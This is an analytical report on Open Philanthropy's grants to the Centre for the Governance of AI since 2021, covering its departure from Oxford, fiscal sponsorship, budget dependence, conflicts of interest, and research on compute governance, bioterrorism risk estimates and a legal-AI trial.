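# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Centre for the Governance of AI since 2021

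## How GovAI left Oxford and how the money reached it

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC. It studies how governments and companies should handle advanced artificial intelligence and trains people for that work. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists the GovAI grants among its own. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives GovAI as an example of field-building, which means finding and training capable people for a research area.

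GovAI dates its founding to 2016, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale University. In 2017 Dafoe joined the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and set up a Governance of AI Program there. FHI was a research institute within the Faculty of Philosophy, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects. The programme became an academic centre of the university in 2018. By the end of 2020, its last full year at Oxford, GovAI had a core team of nine researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators.

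### The exit from Oxford

In 2021 the AI company DeepMind, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, Oxford replied that he could not hold a dual appointment, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his holding one. The team decided to leave and become a nonprofit. They had considered this before because they expected much lower administrative overhead and more room to expand. By then, most of GovAI's members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks.

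Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, gives a different reason in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He writes that GovAI left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. FHI's administrators once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

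These accounts are compatible. The DeepMind offer explains why GovAI left in 2021, and the freeze explains why a group with plans to grow might have wanted to leave anyway. GovAI did not mention a freeze in its announcement, but several of the people it named there still needed the university's approval to join the new organisation, so it had reason not to complain publicly. Sandberg wrote after the closure and warns that his history is not unbiased. Neither account includes the faculty's version. Still, when GovAI reviewed the year, the benefit it singled out was greater flexibility in operations, programme development, hiring and fundraising, the last two of which the faculty had frozen.

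GovAI relaunched in October 2021 with Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group, as Acting Director. Dafoe became President. GovAI said he would advise the organisation and collaborate on research while heading DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team. Although GovAI had legally separated from Oxford, it stayed in the same building as FHI, and Garfinkel remained a research fellow at FHI.

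### The dispute over Dafoe's two roles

The original plan gave Dafoe a larger role. GovAI announced it on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good), and said he would continue as a co-leader. A commenter called "ofer" asked whether the new organisation would still study the regulation of AI companies. Ofer argued that having a DeepMind employee as co-leader would give GovAI a severe conflict of interest over anything it did or avoided doing about regulation. Regulation can affect Alphabet's share price, ofer said, and Alphabet is legally obliged to try to maximise that price, however good its executives' intentions.

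Markus Anderljung, who became GovAI's Head of Policy, agreed that such conflicts needed careful management and said that the team had not yet decided how to handle them. He said GovAI would keep working on regulation. He described most of its policy work so far as "fairly (small c) conservative", seldom taking a side on whether there should be more or less regulation, and linked to seven earlier papers as examples. He also expected that neither industry, policy nor academia would have a majority on the board. If GovAI were to rank AI labs by how responsibly they behaved, for example, he said anyone with a clear conflict would stay out of the decision.

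The sample of papers addresses only part of the objection. Readers can check published work for softness towards companies, but ofer had also asked about projects that nobody started, which are impossible to check. GovAI's ties to DeepMind also predated the job offer. GovAI lists eight authors for *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper with Dafoe as first author, and six of them worked at DeepMind.

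After the relaunch, Anderljung posted a link to a written policy and asked ofer's opinion of it. In a later version, GovAI asks anyone with a moderate or strong conflict of interest to withdraw from the decision concerned. Someone with a strong conflict must also refrain from offering opinions or other input that could plausibly bias the decision. The Director has final authority except on matters that belong to a board, so Dafoe, who chaired the advisory board, did not have the last word on ordinary decisions. GovAI added that it did not "currently" accept donations from for-profit organisations. In ofer's view this was welcome but too weak, because the possibility of future company money could already influence what GovAI wrote.

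On 13 January 2022 ofer withdrew the premise that Alphabet must try to maximise its share price, calling it "probably somewhere between inaccurate and wrong" and regretting having stated it without hedging. The word "legally" had been removed within 90 minutes of the first comment, and ofer was now unsure how far Alphabet behaves like a company that maximises its share price, which might depend on who its major shareholders and directors were. But ofer maintained that the main points stood, and this seems right. A senior employee who has reasons to want his employer to do well has a conflict of interest even without a legal duty to shareholders.

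The episode could not show whether the rules worked, because recusals happen in private. Outsiders cannot fully check the funding either. When ofer asked about a donor named in GovAI's report for 2021, GovAI removed the name, as the donor wished, and confirmed only that the donor was a non-profit organisation with money from outside the AI industry. Dafoe's formal role ended in 2024, when the advisory board became a board of directors and he left.

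### How a grant reached GovAI

Open Philanthropy first supported this work through gifts made directly to universities. In 2017 it recommended two gifts to Yale for Dafoe's research, and it later recommended another to Oxford. From 2020 the funding became less direct, because GovAI was first part of a university and then, for three years, had no charity of its own.

Open Philanthropy reviews a proposal, decides on an amount to recommend and publishes a short page about the grant. Good Ventures then lists the same grant. For the December 2021 grant, the text on Good Ventures' page, *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building*, is nearly identical to Open Philanthropy's, with "our" changed to "Open Philanthropy's".

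The payment is the least visible step, because neither of those two pages records whose account the money left, or when. The names Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures Foundation are close to interchangeable in practice. At the receiving end, Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) treats such grants as income from Open Philanthropy, but also describes one fund bearing Open Philanthropy's name as holding money for projects that the Good Ventures Foundation supports.

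The payment then goes to an organisation that can legally accept it on GovAI's behalf. For most of the period this was a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages money for a project with no charitable status of its own. The sponsor records the money as a restricted fund, which it may use only for the purpose the donor set. GovAI's staff can spend the money only after that, under the legal authority of the sponsor's trustees.

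The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is an American charity that gives university research groups free services and support. In May 2020, while GovAI was still at Oxford, Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 to GovAI "via" the Initiative so that two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher could visit. A committee set the figure by combining its members' judgments. The grant page doesn't explain why the money went through the Initiative, but Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, on a 2017 grant for a group at the University of California, Berkeley, says that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services. In a later grant to the Initiative, Open Philanthropy described the Initiative's help as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university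 channels".

That would have mattered at Oxford in 2020, when the faculty's freeze began. In its report for that year, GovAI welcomed two visiting senior researchers, Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager. The grant was very probably meant for them, and both were in the core team when GovAI relaunched.

When GovAI left Oxford, it needed a legal home immediately, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a British charity in the same building, became its fiscal sponsor in 2021. The charity later changed its name to Effective Ventures. GovAI called the sponsorship temporary, but it lasted until 2024. The December 2021 grant for field-building went through the charity. Open Philanthropy's page on its next grant, for general support in 2023, doesn't name a sponsor, but GovAI was still a project of Effective Ventures, so the money presumably went through it too.

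As GovAI's sponsor, Effective Ventures handled operational functions for it, sparing it much of the work of running a charity. But until GovAI had its own charity, as it acknowledged, it was under the authority of the Effective Ventures trustees. GovAI's own advisory board could only make recommendations, though GovAI was committed to following them. GovAI wrote that it operated autonomously from the sponsor's other projects, but the trustees had final legal authority over it. Effective Ventures depended on Open Philanthropy, GovAI's main funder, for most of its income. In the year to June 2024, two Open Philanthropy employees, Claire Zabel and Eli Rose, served on the Effective Ventures board, with terms that overlapped for about seven weeks. According to the charity's accounts, both had "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about several of the charity's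 projects, which are not named in the accounts.

As a sponsored project, GovAI was also exposed to the troubles of its sponsor, Effective Ventures. One of Effective Ventures' donors, the FTX Foundation, filed for bankruptcy protection in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Effective Ventures agreed to repay £3.3 million, and the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened an inquiry. It later found that the trustees had acted diligently and met their legal duties. In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn all their sponsored projects into independent organisations. They said only that this was the best way to serve the charity's purposes, so any connection with FTX is a guess, though a natural one. GovAI completed its separation on 15 November 2024.

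GovAI left Oxford in 2021 but became legally independent only in 2024, when it became its own charity. The new GovAI is an American nonprofit with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It wholly controls a British subsidiary, a company limited by guarantee. Each has its own staff and board, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), and the British board consists of the philosopher Toby Ord and two GovAI employees. GovAI can now receive grants without an intermediary. Its operations team more than doubled during the year, partly to take over work that Effective Ventures had done.

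### General support and project grants

Open Philanthropy has given GovAI both general support, which GovAI may spend on any of its work, and project grants, which pay for a stated purpose. The 2017 gifts to Yale were project grants that covered two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences and other research expenses, as well as Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance.

General support gives GovAI more freedom than a restricted grant when plans change. GovAI had once received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruist funder, to cover one employee for two years. Part of it went unspent, and according to Effective Ventures' accounts, £166,235 went back to the fund's side of the charity in the year to June 2024. If the money had been general support, GovAI could have used it to hire someone else or pay rent, or kept it in reserve. General support also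 lets GovAI start work on a question before any donor has thought to fund it, which is valuable in a field that changes as fast as AI.

Effective Ventures, GovAI's fiscal sponsor, recorded all of GovAI's money as restricted, including general support, because it could not spend that money on its other projects. This restriction did not determine how GovAI itself used the money.

Open Philanthropy's labels are also less distinct in practice than their definitions. It called the 2020 grant general support, but in the next sentence described the three visits that GovAI intended to pay for. The 2021 grant was for field-building, but Open Philanthropy expected GovAI to use it for research and for developing a "talent pipeline", which make up most of GovAI's work. When Open Philanthropy moved to general support in 2023, it described GovAI's work in almost the same words, so the change of label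 may have made little practical difference. Open Philanthropy continued to give both kinds of grant after the separation. In February 2025 it listed one for general support and a smaller one for field-building.

Flexible funding is of little use if the host organisation will not let it be spent, as FHI found at Oxford. Open Philanthropy recommended £13.3 million for FHI in 2018, at the time the largest donation in the faculty's history. Sandberg reports that a large part remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze hiring. Leaving the university removed that obstacle for GovAI. General support goes into a common budget, so nobody outside GovAI can match a particular grant to a particular paper or fellow.

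## The grants and their share of GovAI's budget

Open Philanthropy recommended about $9.1 million in grants to GovAI between December 2021 and the end of 2024, and the total reached about $16.3 million by June 2025. Most of the amounts in the table come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants. The table includes the 2020 grant, from GovAI's time at Oxford, only for comparison, and the totals exclude it. A dash marks a grant with no known term.

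| Date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | – | General support (three visiting researchers) |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Two years | Field-building |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | – | Workshop on compute strategy |
| September 2022 | $19,200 | – | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | – | General support |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | – | General support |
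| November 2024 | $600,000 | Three years | General support |
| November 2024 | $400,000 | Two years | General support |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | – | General support (two grants) |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | – | Field-building |
| May 2025 | $1,000,000 | – | Not confirmed |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | – | General support |

The last known grant is from June 2025 and is listed in Good Ventures' *GovAI* (2025). Good Ventures also mentions there that Open Philanthropy supported GovAI in May, but gives no amount or purpose, so the table's $1 million figure for the May grant is less certain than the others. Without that grant, the total to June 2025 is $15.3 million.

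The list has no general-support grant dated 2022. It has two smaller grants from that year, totaling less than $70,000, one for a workshop on computing power and the other for a research assistant. *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which compiles grants from several funders, dates both to September. The December 2021 grant was for two years, so it also covered 2022.

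In an earlier version of its page for the 2023 grant, Open Philanthropy gave the amount as $1.5 million and noted that it had updated this figure in March 2024. In July 2024 it raised the figure to $3 million but left the award date at May 2023. It published no reason for either change. Half of the money dated 2023 was therefore decided on in 2024, which matters when comparing grants with a particular year's budget.

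Open Philanthropy also split some of its support into separate grants. The general support of February 2025 consists of two grants, for which Good Ventures gives only the total. In November 2024 there were two more, one of $400,000 over two years and one of $600,000 over three. No reason is given for either split. The field-building grant of February 2025 seems to belong to a separate line of funding. According to the grant text on Longterm Wiki, it followed the December 2021 grant, which was also for field-building. The text doesn't mention the four general-support grants made in between.

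### How much of the budget the grants covered

GovAI names its large donors in its annual reports, except those who want to stay anonymous, but doesn't publish how much each one gave. Outsiders have to estimate Open Philanthropy's share from its grants.

GovAI gave no figure for its 2021 expenses, so the comparison for that year is with the money it raised. Garfinkel reported that GovAI had raised $3.8 million in 2021 for its activities "in the coming years". The December 2021 grant would be two thirds of that if he counted it, which he very probably did, because the other known gifts of 2021 total far less than $3.8 million. According to the EA Forum's topic page on GovAI, by July 2022 the organization had received just under $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy's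 share of the three combined would be almost four fifths, but its figure evidently includes the 2020 grant, and the page leaves out several other donors.

GovAI's expense figures are available from 2023 onwards. Expenses were $3.9 million in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), $6.07 million in 2024, and $11.9 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The next table shows each year's grants as a share of that year's expenses. The last column shows the same calculation with the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy added to the 2023 grant counted in the year it was added.

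| Year | Grants dated that year | GovAI's expenses | Grants as share of expenses | Share with the July 2024 increase counted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.0 million | $3.9 million | 77% | 38% |
| 2024 | $3.5 million | $6.07 million | 58% | 82% |
| 2025 | $7.2 million | $11.9 million | 61% | 61% |
| All three | $13.7 million | $21.9 million | 63% | 63% |

The yearly shares are only a rough guide. The 2024 share is 58% or 82% depending on how one grant increase is counted, although GovAI received and spent the same money either way. Multi-year grants also distort the shares. The $600,000 from November 2024 counts entirely towards 2024, though it was meant to last until about the end of 2027. The table also leaves the December 2021 grant out of 2023, although the grant's second year fell mostly in that year. If GovAI spent that grant evenly, the grant supplied about $1.3 million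 in 2023, a third of the year's expenses. GovAI reported drawing on $4.2 million in 2023 from a mixture of recent donations and earlier commitments.

The three-year figure is more reliable because some of these errors cancel out, though it still leaves out whatever remained of the 2021 grant and includes money meant for 2026 and later. Without the uncertain million from May 2025, it falls to 58%. Around three fifths seems a reasonable estimate. It is consistent with GovAI's statement, made before it became independent in 2024, that most of its funding until then had come from Open Philanthropy.

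In its report on 2023, finished in about May 2024, GovAI said it expected "a substantial new commitment" from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its expenses for two years, with room for growth. Over the rest of 2024, Open Philanthropy added $5 million, counting the increase to the 2023 grant. That would have covered most of two years' spending at the 2023 level, but GovAI grew much faster than its 2023 budget suggested. It spent about $18 million across 2024 and 2025, and $5 million is only 28% of that. The forecast held only because Open Philanthropy gave another $7.2 million in 2025, some of which may have been part of the original commitment.

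### Staff and spending

GovAI had about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024, 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025, counting permanent and visiting positions. Another six were due to start in January 2026. The research team grew from 11 to 17 during 2025.

In 2025 GovAI's expenses nearly doubled, while its staff grew by a third. Part of the difference is the cost of offices. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025. Facilities and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the new space, took about 20% of the year's expenses, or about $2.4 million, compared with roughly $600,000 in 2024. Staff costs also nearly doubled, from about $3.6 million to $7.1 million, and stayed at about 60% of the total. They include payments to seasonal fellows, whose number at least doubled, so GovAI was paying more people than the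 40 in its headcount.

The remaining fifth of the 2025 budget went to contractors, events and travel. GovAI expects its larger operations team to let it take on up to 30 more staff over the coming years. It is also setting up a new office in Washington.

Rent and salaries are difficult to cut quickly, so this growth makes GovAI more exposed if a large funder leaves. Of the 2024 and 2025 grants, only the two from November 2024, worth $1 million in total, have a published term that runs past 2025, though the others may well run past it too. GovAI gives no figure for its reserves in the finance sections of its annual reports, so outsiders can't tell how long it could continue without new grants.

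### The other donors

When it relaunched in 2021, GovAI thanked two funders besides Open Philanthropy: the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. By the end of that year it had also received money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and from the donor who asked for anonymity.

In 2023 GovAI's large donors included the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor, and small donors gave over $100,000 in total. In 2024 GovAI again named the Waking Up Foundation, along with Longview Philanthropy, Frank Batten IV and "several anonymous donors". In 2025 it named Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and people who gave through two donation websites.

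Only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's gifts can be followed in any detail. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI* lists six grants to GovAI that all appear to be from this fund:

- $253,000 and $17,000 in January 2021, while GovAI was still at Oxford
- $591,000 in July 2021
- $116,000 in January 2023
- $5,000 in July 2023
- $756,000 in 2025

These add up to about $1.7 million, roughly a tenth of what Open Philanthropy has given since GovAI left Oxford. The 2025 figure is also less certain than it looks, because only $60,000 of it was an ordinary grant. The other $696,000 was a matching pledge, normally a promise to match what other donors give. Even if GovAI received all the money, it covered about 6% of that year's expenses.

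By subtraction, roughly two fifths of GovAI's spending from 2023 to 2025 came from donors other than Open Philanthropy or from money GovAI already had. Most of that can't be traced to particular donors. Longview and the anonymous donors of 2024 may have given a lot or fairly little.

### Independence from the main funder

GovAI turns down company donations and has a published rule against accepting any money it believes might compromise "the independence or accuracy of our work". The ban on company money is easy to apply, but the other rule depends on GovAI's own judgment. It is hard to see how GovAI could apply that rule to Open Philanthropy, since it would lose more than half its budget by refusing the money.

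The ban on company money also doesn't cover donors who own part of an AI company, so it is a weaker guarantee of independence from the industry than it sounds. Investors in the $124 million funding round that the AI company Anthropic announced in May 2021 included Moskovitz, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, all sources of GovAI's money. GovAI advises AI companies on their safety frameworks and governments on how to regulate them, so its work could affect the value of such investments. This interest is less direct than that of a company paying for research about itself, and it isn't evidence that anyone acted on it.

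Ajeya Cotra, then an Open Philanthropy employee, sat on GovAI's five-member advisory board from the relaunch until 2024. GovAI had promised to follow the board's recommendations, so an employee of its main funder had a real say in how it was run. GovAI's recusal rules would presumably have kept her out of decisions about how much to rely on Open Philanthropy.

Her seat could also have affected the funder. An employee who helps to guide a grantee knows its plans and can help her employer make better-informed grants, but she may also find it harder to criticise the grantee. In its short write-ups of the grants, Open Philanthropy doesn't mention her seat or say whether she took part in decisions about GovAI.

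Cotra and Dafoe left the board at the same time in 2024. GovAI thanked them both and did not link either departure to a conflict of interest. It then considered dozens of candidates and added two academics, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. None of the five directors named in the 2025 report is described as working for Open Philanthropy or for an AI developer. GovAI's most visible tie to Open Philanthropy is therefore gone, but it depends on the funder's money as much as before.

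The dependence is almost entirely on GovAI's side. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder directed over $1 billion in 2025, so the grants to GovAI were less than 1% of its giving that year. Ending them would barely change the funder's budget, but GovAI would have to find new donors quickly or shrink. This dependence can affect GovAI's work even if Open Philanthropy asks for nothing, because researchers can guess what a funder would dislike. General support and multi-year terms give some protection, since GovAI can disagree with its funder without immediately losing money.

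### What the funder has published about its reasons

Open Philanthropy has published very little about why it funds GovAI. Its 45-word text on the October 2024 grant is typical of those it has published for grants since 2021. Open Philanthropy gives the amount, says that GovAI does research and helps to build a research community, and names the previous grant and the focus area. It doesn't discuss what earlier grants had achieved, what it expected from the $2.5 million, or why it chose that amount.

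Open Philanthropy published less of its reasoning as the grants grew. It gave its fullest explanation for the $450,000 grant from 2020, the second-smallest of the general-support grants. On that grant's page, it mentioned its committee, referred readers to its earlier write-ups for the pros and cons, and disclosed that GovAI staff had reviewed the page before publication.

Open Philanthropy may have examined GovAI closely before each grant, even though the public text is short. A funder that wants honest criticism of a grantee has good reasons to keep some of it private. The repeated grants show that Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to continue, but they aren't independent evidence that GovAI does good work, because readers can't check whether Open Philanthropy was right.

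### The plan to find more donors

In its report on 2023, GovAI called Open Philanthropy its largest funder to date and said that a wider range of supporters was important for its resilience. It expected to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. A year later it repeated the aim and expected to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025. In its report on 2025, it named eleven new operations staff, none with a fundraising title, and did not mention the plan.

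The grants don't suggest that GovAI has become much less dependent on Open Philanthropy either. Open Philanthropy's awards and GovAI's expenses both roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so the ratio between them barely changed. New donors might also add less independence than their number implies. Several of GovAI's past funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, belong to the same effective altruism movement as Open Philanthropy. More money from them would protect GovAI if one funder withdrew, but they may well share Open Philanthropy's views about which AI risks deserve attention.

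## The research and policy advice

GovAI's research has moved from broad questions about AI and world politics to narrower ones that companies and officials have to answer. In 2021, political science was the largest category on its publication list. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, for example, proposed a way to tell which technologies deserve attention at the highest levels of government. GovAI researchers also surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers about the ethics and governance of AI and where they would want to live and work.

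The other notable line of work was cooperative AI, the study of how AI could help people and machines cooperate. GovAI says the 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* led to the creation of a $15 million foundation for the field, which is more than Open Philanthropy gave GovAI between December 2021 and the end of 2024. But the paper came out while GovAI was still at Oxford, and nearly everything on the 2021 list appeared before the December 2021 grant, so earlier funders deserve the credit for that work.

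GovAI still pursues some of these interests. It runs surveys, and its earlier work on cooperation between machines is followed by research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In 2025, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed shared technical systems for agents, such as protocols that link an agent to a user who can be held accountable for its actions. By then, most of GovAI's agenda had shifted to "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The shift began with work on the computer chips that these models need.

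### Chips as a point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". People can copy data, algorithms and trained models cheaply, which makes them hard to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are different because they are physical objects:

- They are detectable. Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power, which is difficult to hide.
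- They are excludable. A government or supplier can refuse to hand over a chip.
- They are quantifiable. Others can measure and verify how much computing power a developer has.

The supply chain also makes regulation easier, because a regulator has few companies to deal with: a small number dominate the design of the chips, their manufacture and the lithography machines that manufacturers need.

The paper describes twelve ways to use these properties. Some would let governments see what developers are doing, for example through an international chip registry or a rule that cloud companies report large training runs. Others would change who gets computing power, or enforce rules directly. Physical limits on the connections between chips could stop anyone from joining them into a very large cluster, and a system of shared control could block a risky training run unless several parties agreed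 to it. Its authors disagreed about "which of these, if any, would be desirable", so the paper is more a list of options than a recommendation.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" also gives reasons why governing AI through computing power may fail. Better algorithms and chips reduce the cost of reaching a given capability, so a fixed limit on computing power becomes less useful over time. A small specialised model can be dangerous without using much computing power. Export controls and similar rules give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. Monitoring can expose personal data and trade secrets, and whoever controls the chips gains a lot of power. The paper suggests exempting small-scale computing, using advance controls only for risks that justify them, and periodically reviewing the list of controlled technologies. It acknowledges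 that its focus on deep learning, which needs more computing power than some other kinds of AI, biases it towards finding that computing power matters.

The first of these limits seems the most serious, because a control on chips also does little about a trained model that someone has already copied. GovAI's later work addresses this problem. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued that restricting AI systems becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that society also needs ways to avoid, withstand and repair the harm. In 2025 Toby Ord, a member of GovAI's board, examined the trend towards using more computing power when a model runs, which a rule based only on the computing power used in training could miss.

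GovAI's other main subject in this period was regulation. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by five GovAI researchers, discusses how specific the law should be. A principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" leaves companies a lot of discretion, while a rule that names a testing protocol is easier to check but may go out of date. The paper concludes that the right level of detail depends on the requirement and can change over time.

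In 2025 GovAI set up two teams. The Risk Management Team, under Jonas Freund, studies how companies should run their safety frameworks. The Threat Modelling Team, which Luca Righetti started and John Halstead now leads, estimates how AI could cause harm. GovAI also did more research on the economics of AI and more work for American policymakers. Amelia Michael, for example, found that a data centre would cost about the same in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States, so cost alone probably doesn't explain why American companies want to build there.

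### From a capability test to expected deaths

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but these tests don't measure how many people might die. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to estimate that number from test results for one threat, an individual or very small group that engineers a virus to start an epidemic.

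He supposes that a future AI system passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial shows that the system raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can produce an influenza virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. In the second, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In a 2023 study, teams that had only the internet scored 3.5.

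The model then multiplies six quantities. The first four differ between biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience, graduates in science and engineering, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. The table gives the central estimates for the three groups in that order.

| Quantity | Today | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged |
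| Share able to make the virus in a laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
| Share of those able to overcome practical obstacles, such as the police | 67% / 26% / 26% | Unchanged |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | Unchanged |

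In his tables, Righetti labels the third quantity as the share "caught or otherwise stopped", but his definition and results only make sense if it is the share that succeeds. He also gives 33% instead of 26% in his summary.

The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 12,000 extra deaths are an average over many years, most of which would have no such epidemic. Righetti puts the extra harm at about $100 billion a year, using an American government figure for the value of a life. These figures exclude the effect of added safeguards, which he thinks could reduce the risk substantially.

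In the fourth row, Righetti assumes that twice as many people per million would try in the two less expert groups, because success would look more likely. Without that assumption, multiplying his central estimates gives a yearly chance of about 0.7%, so nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about motivation. He rates the public evidence on this quantity as low.

His ranges are very wide. He puts 90% of the probability between 0.02% and 1.4% a year today, and between 0.15% and 13% with the AI system. The top of the first range is higher than the central estimate of the second. His range for deaths with the AI system is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

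Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. Righetti calls the results similar to his, which is fair given the ranges, but the reviewers' figures imply about half as many extra deaths. The experts alone differed more from him, with a median that rose from 5,000 deaths to 7,000. All the reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning and estimates, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement.

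The report is more useful for locating disagreements than as a forecast, because a company that rejects the 1.0% figure can see which of the six quantities it would have to change. Righetti recommends specific safeguards over a broad restriction of AI, since the same systems could help science and medicine. His work on threats extends beyond biology, and GovAI's *Luca Righetti* page features a paper on how language models could affect bomb plots.

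### A trial of AI in legal work

In a more conventional experiment from GovAI's economics research, GovAI's Sam Manning worked with Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and four others to test whether AI tools make legal work better or faster. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports a sample of 127 students from two law schools, fewer than the 153 in the trial's registration.

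The students did six assignments that a junior lawyer might get. For each assignment, they had no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups and rotated the tools, so each student did two assignments under each condition (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). This is a good design because differences in ability between students are less likely to look like an effect of the tools.

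Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The researchers defined productivity as the average grade divided by the minutes spent, so a student who did equally good work in half the time would show a gain of 100%. The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that productivity rose on five of the six assignments, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. Quality improved on four assignments. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented facts or cases, while those with Vincent AI made about as many such errors as students without AI.

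Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) published the trial in the *Journal of Law and Empirical Analysis*, reporting gains of 50% to 130%, again on five of six assignments. The abstract doesn't explain why the figures changed, but the main finding is the same. In both versions the gains were largest on complex work such as drafting a persuasive letter.

Two features of the trial call for some caution. The students reported their own times, and time is half of the productivity measure. According to the registry entry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the researchers also first registered the trial on 20 December 2024, after students had done the work between 1 October and 4 November. The registration therefore can't rule out that the researchers chose their measures after seeing some of the data. Still, reporting errors alone are unlikely to explain an effect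 this large. The result probably applies less to experienced lawyers, who have more to lose from an invented case and already work faster than students.

### Advice to governments and companies

Most public information about GovAI's advice comes from GovAI itself. One exception is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists GovAI among about 30 civil society reviewers in its acknowledgements. This confirms that GovAI took part, but not that its comments changed the report. GovAI had a larger role in the 2025 edition, for which it lists Manning and Garfinkel among the writers.

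The centre also worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, to develop the idea of a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other dangerous industries already use safety cases. In one template from 2024, a developer argues that a model can't add much to the risk of cyberattacks because its hacking abilities are too weak. That argument no longer holds once later models become good at hacking, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards work. In November 2024 the two organisations held a conference on safety frameworks, with 51 papers and about 100 participants from companies, universities and civil society.

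GovAI's most formal policy role was in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. From 2024 Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting and worked on the part about models that pose systemic risks. A vice-chair has far more influence over the text than an outside commenter, but shares it with the other drafters, and the published code doesn't show who contributed what. Other GovAI staff gave expert opinions on the scope of the Act to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

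GovAI has also lent people to public bodies. In 2024, staff spent time at the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and at the AI Security Institute, and two people joined the Strategic Foresight Unit of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the United States, GovAI relied more on public comments. According to GovAI, researchers answered three requests for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also commented on a plan to make developers report large models and computing clusters, a measure that Sastry and colleagues had discussed.

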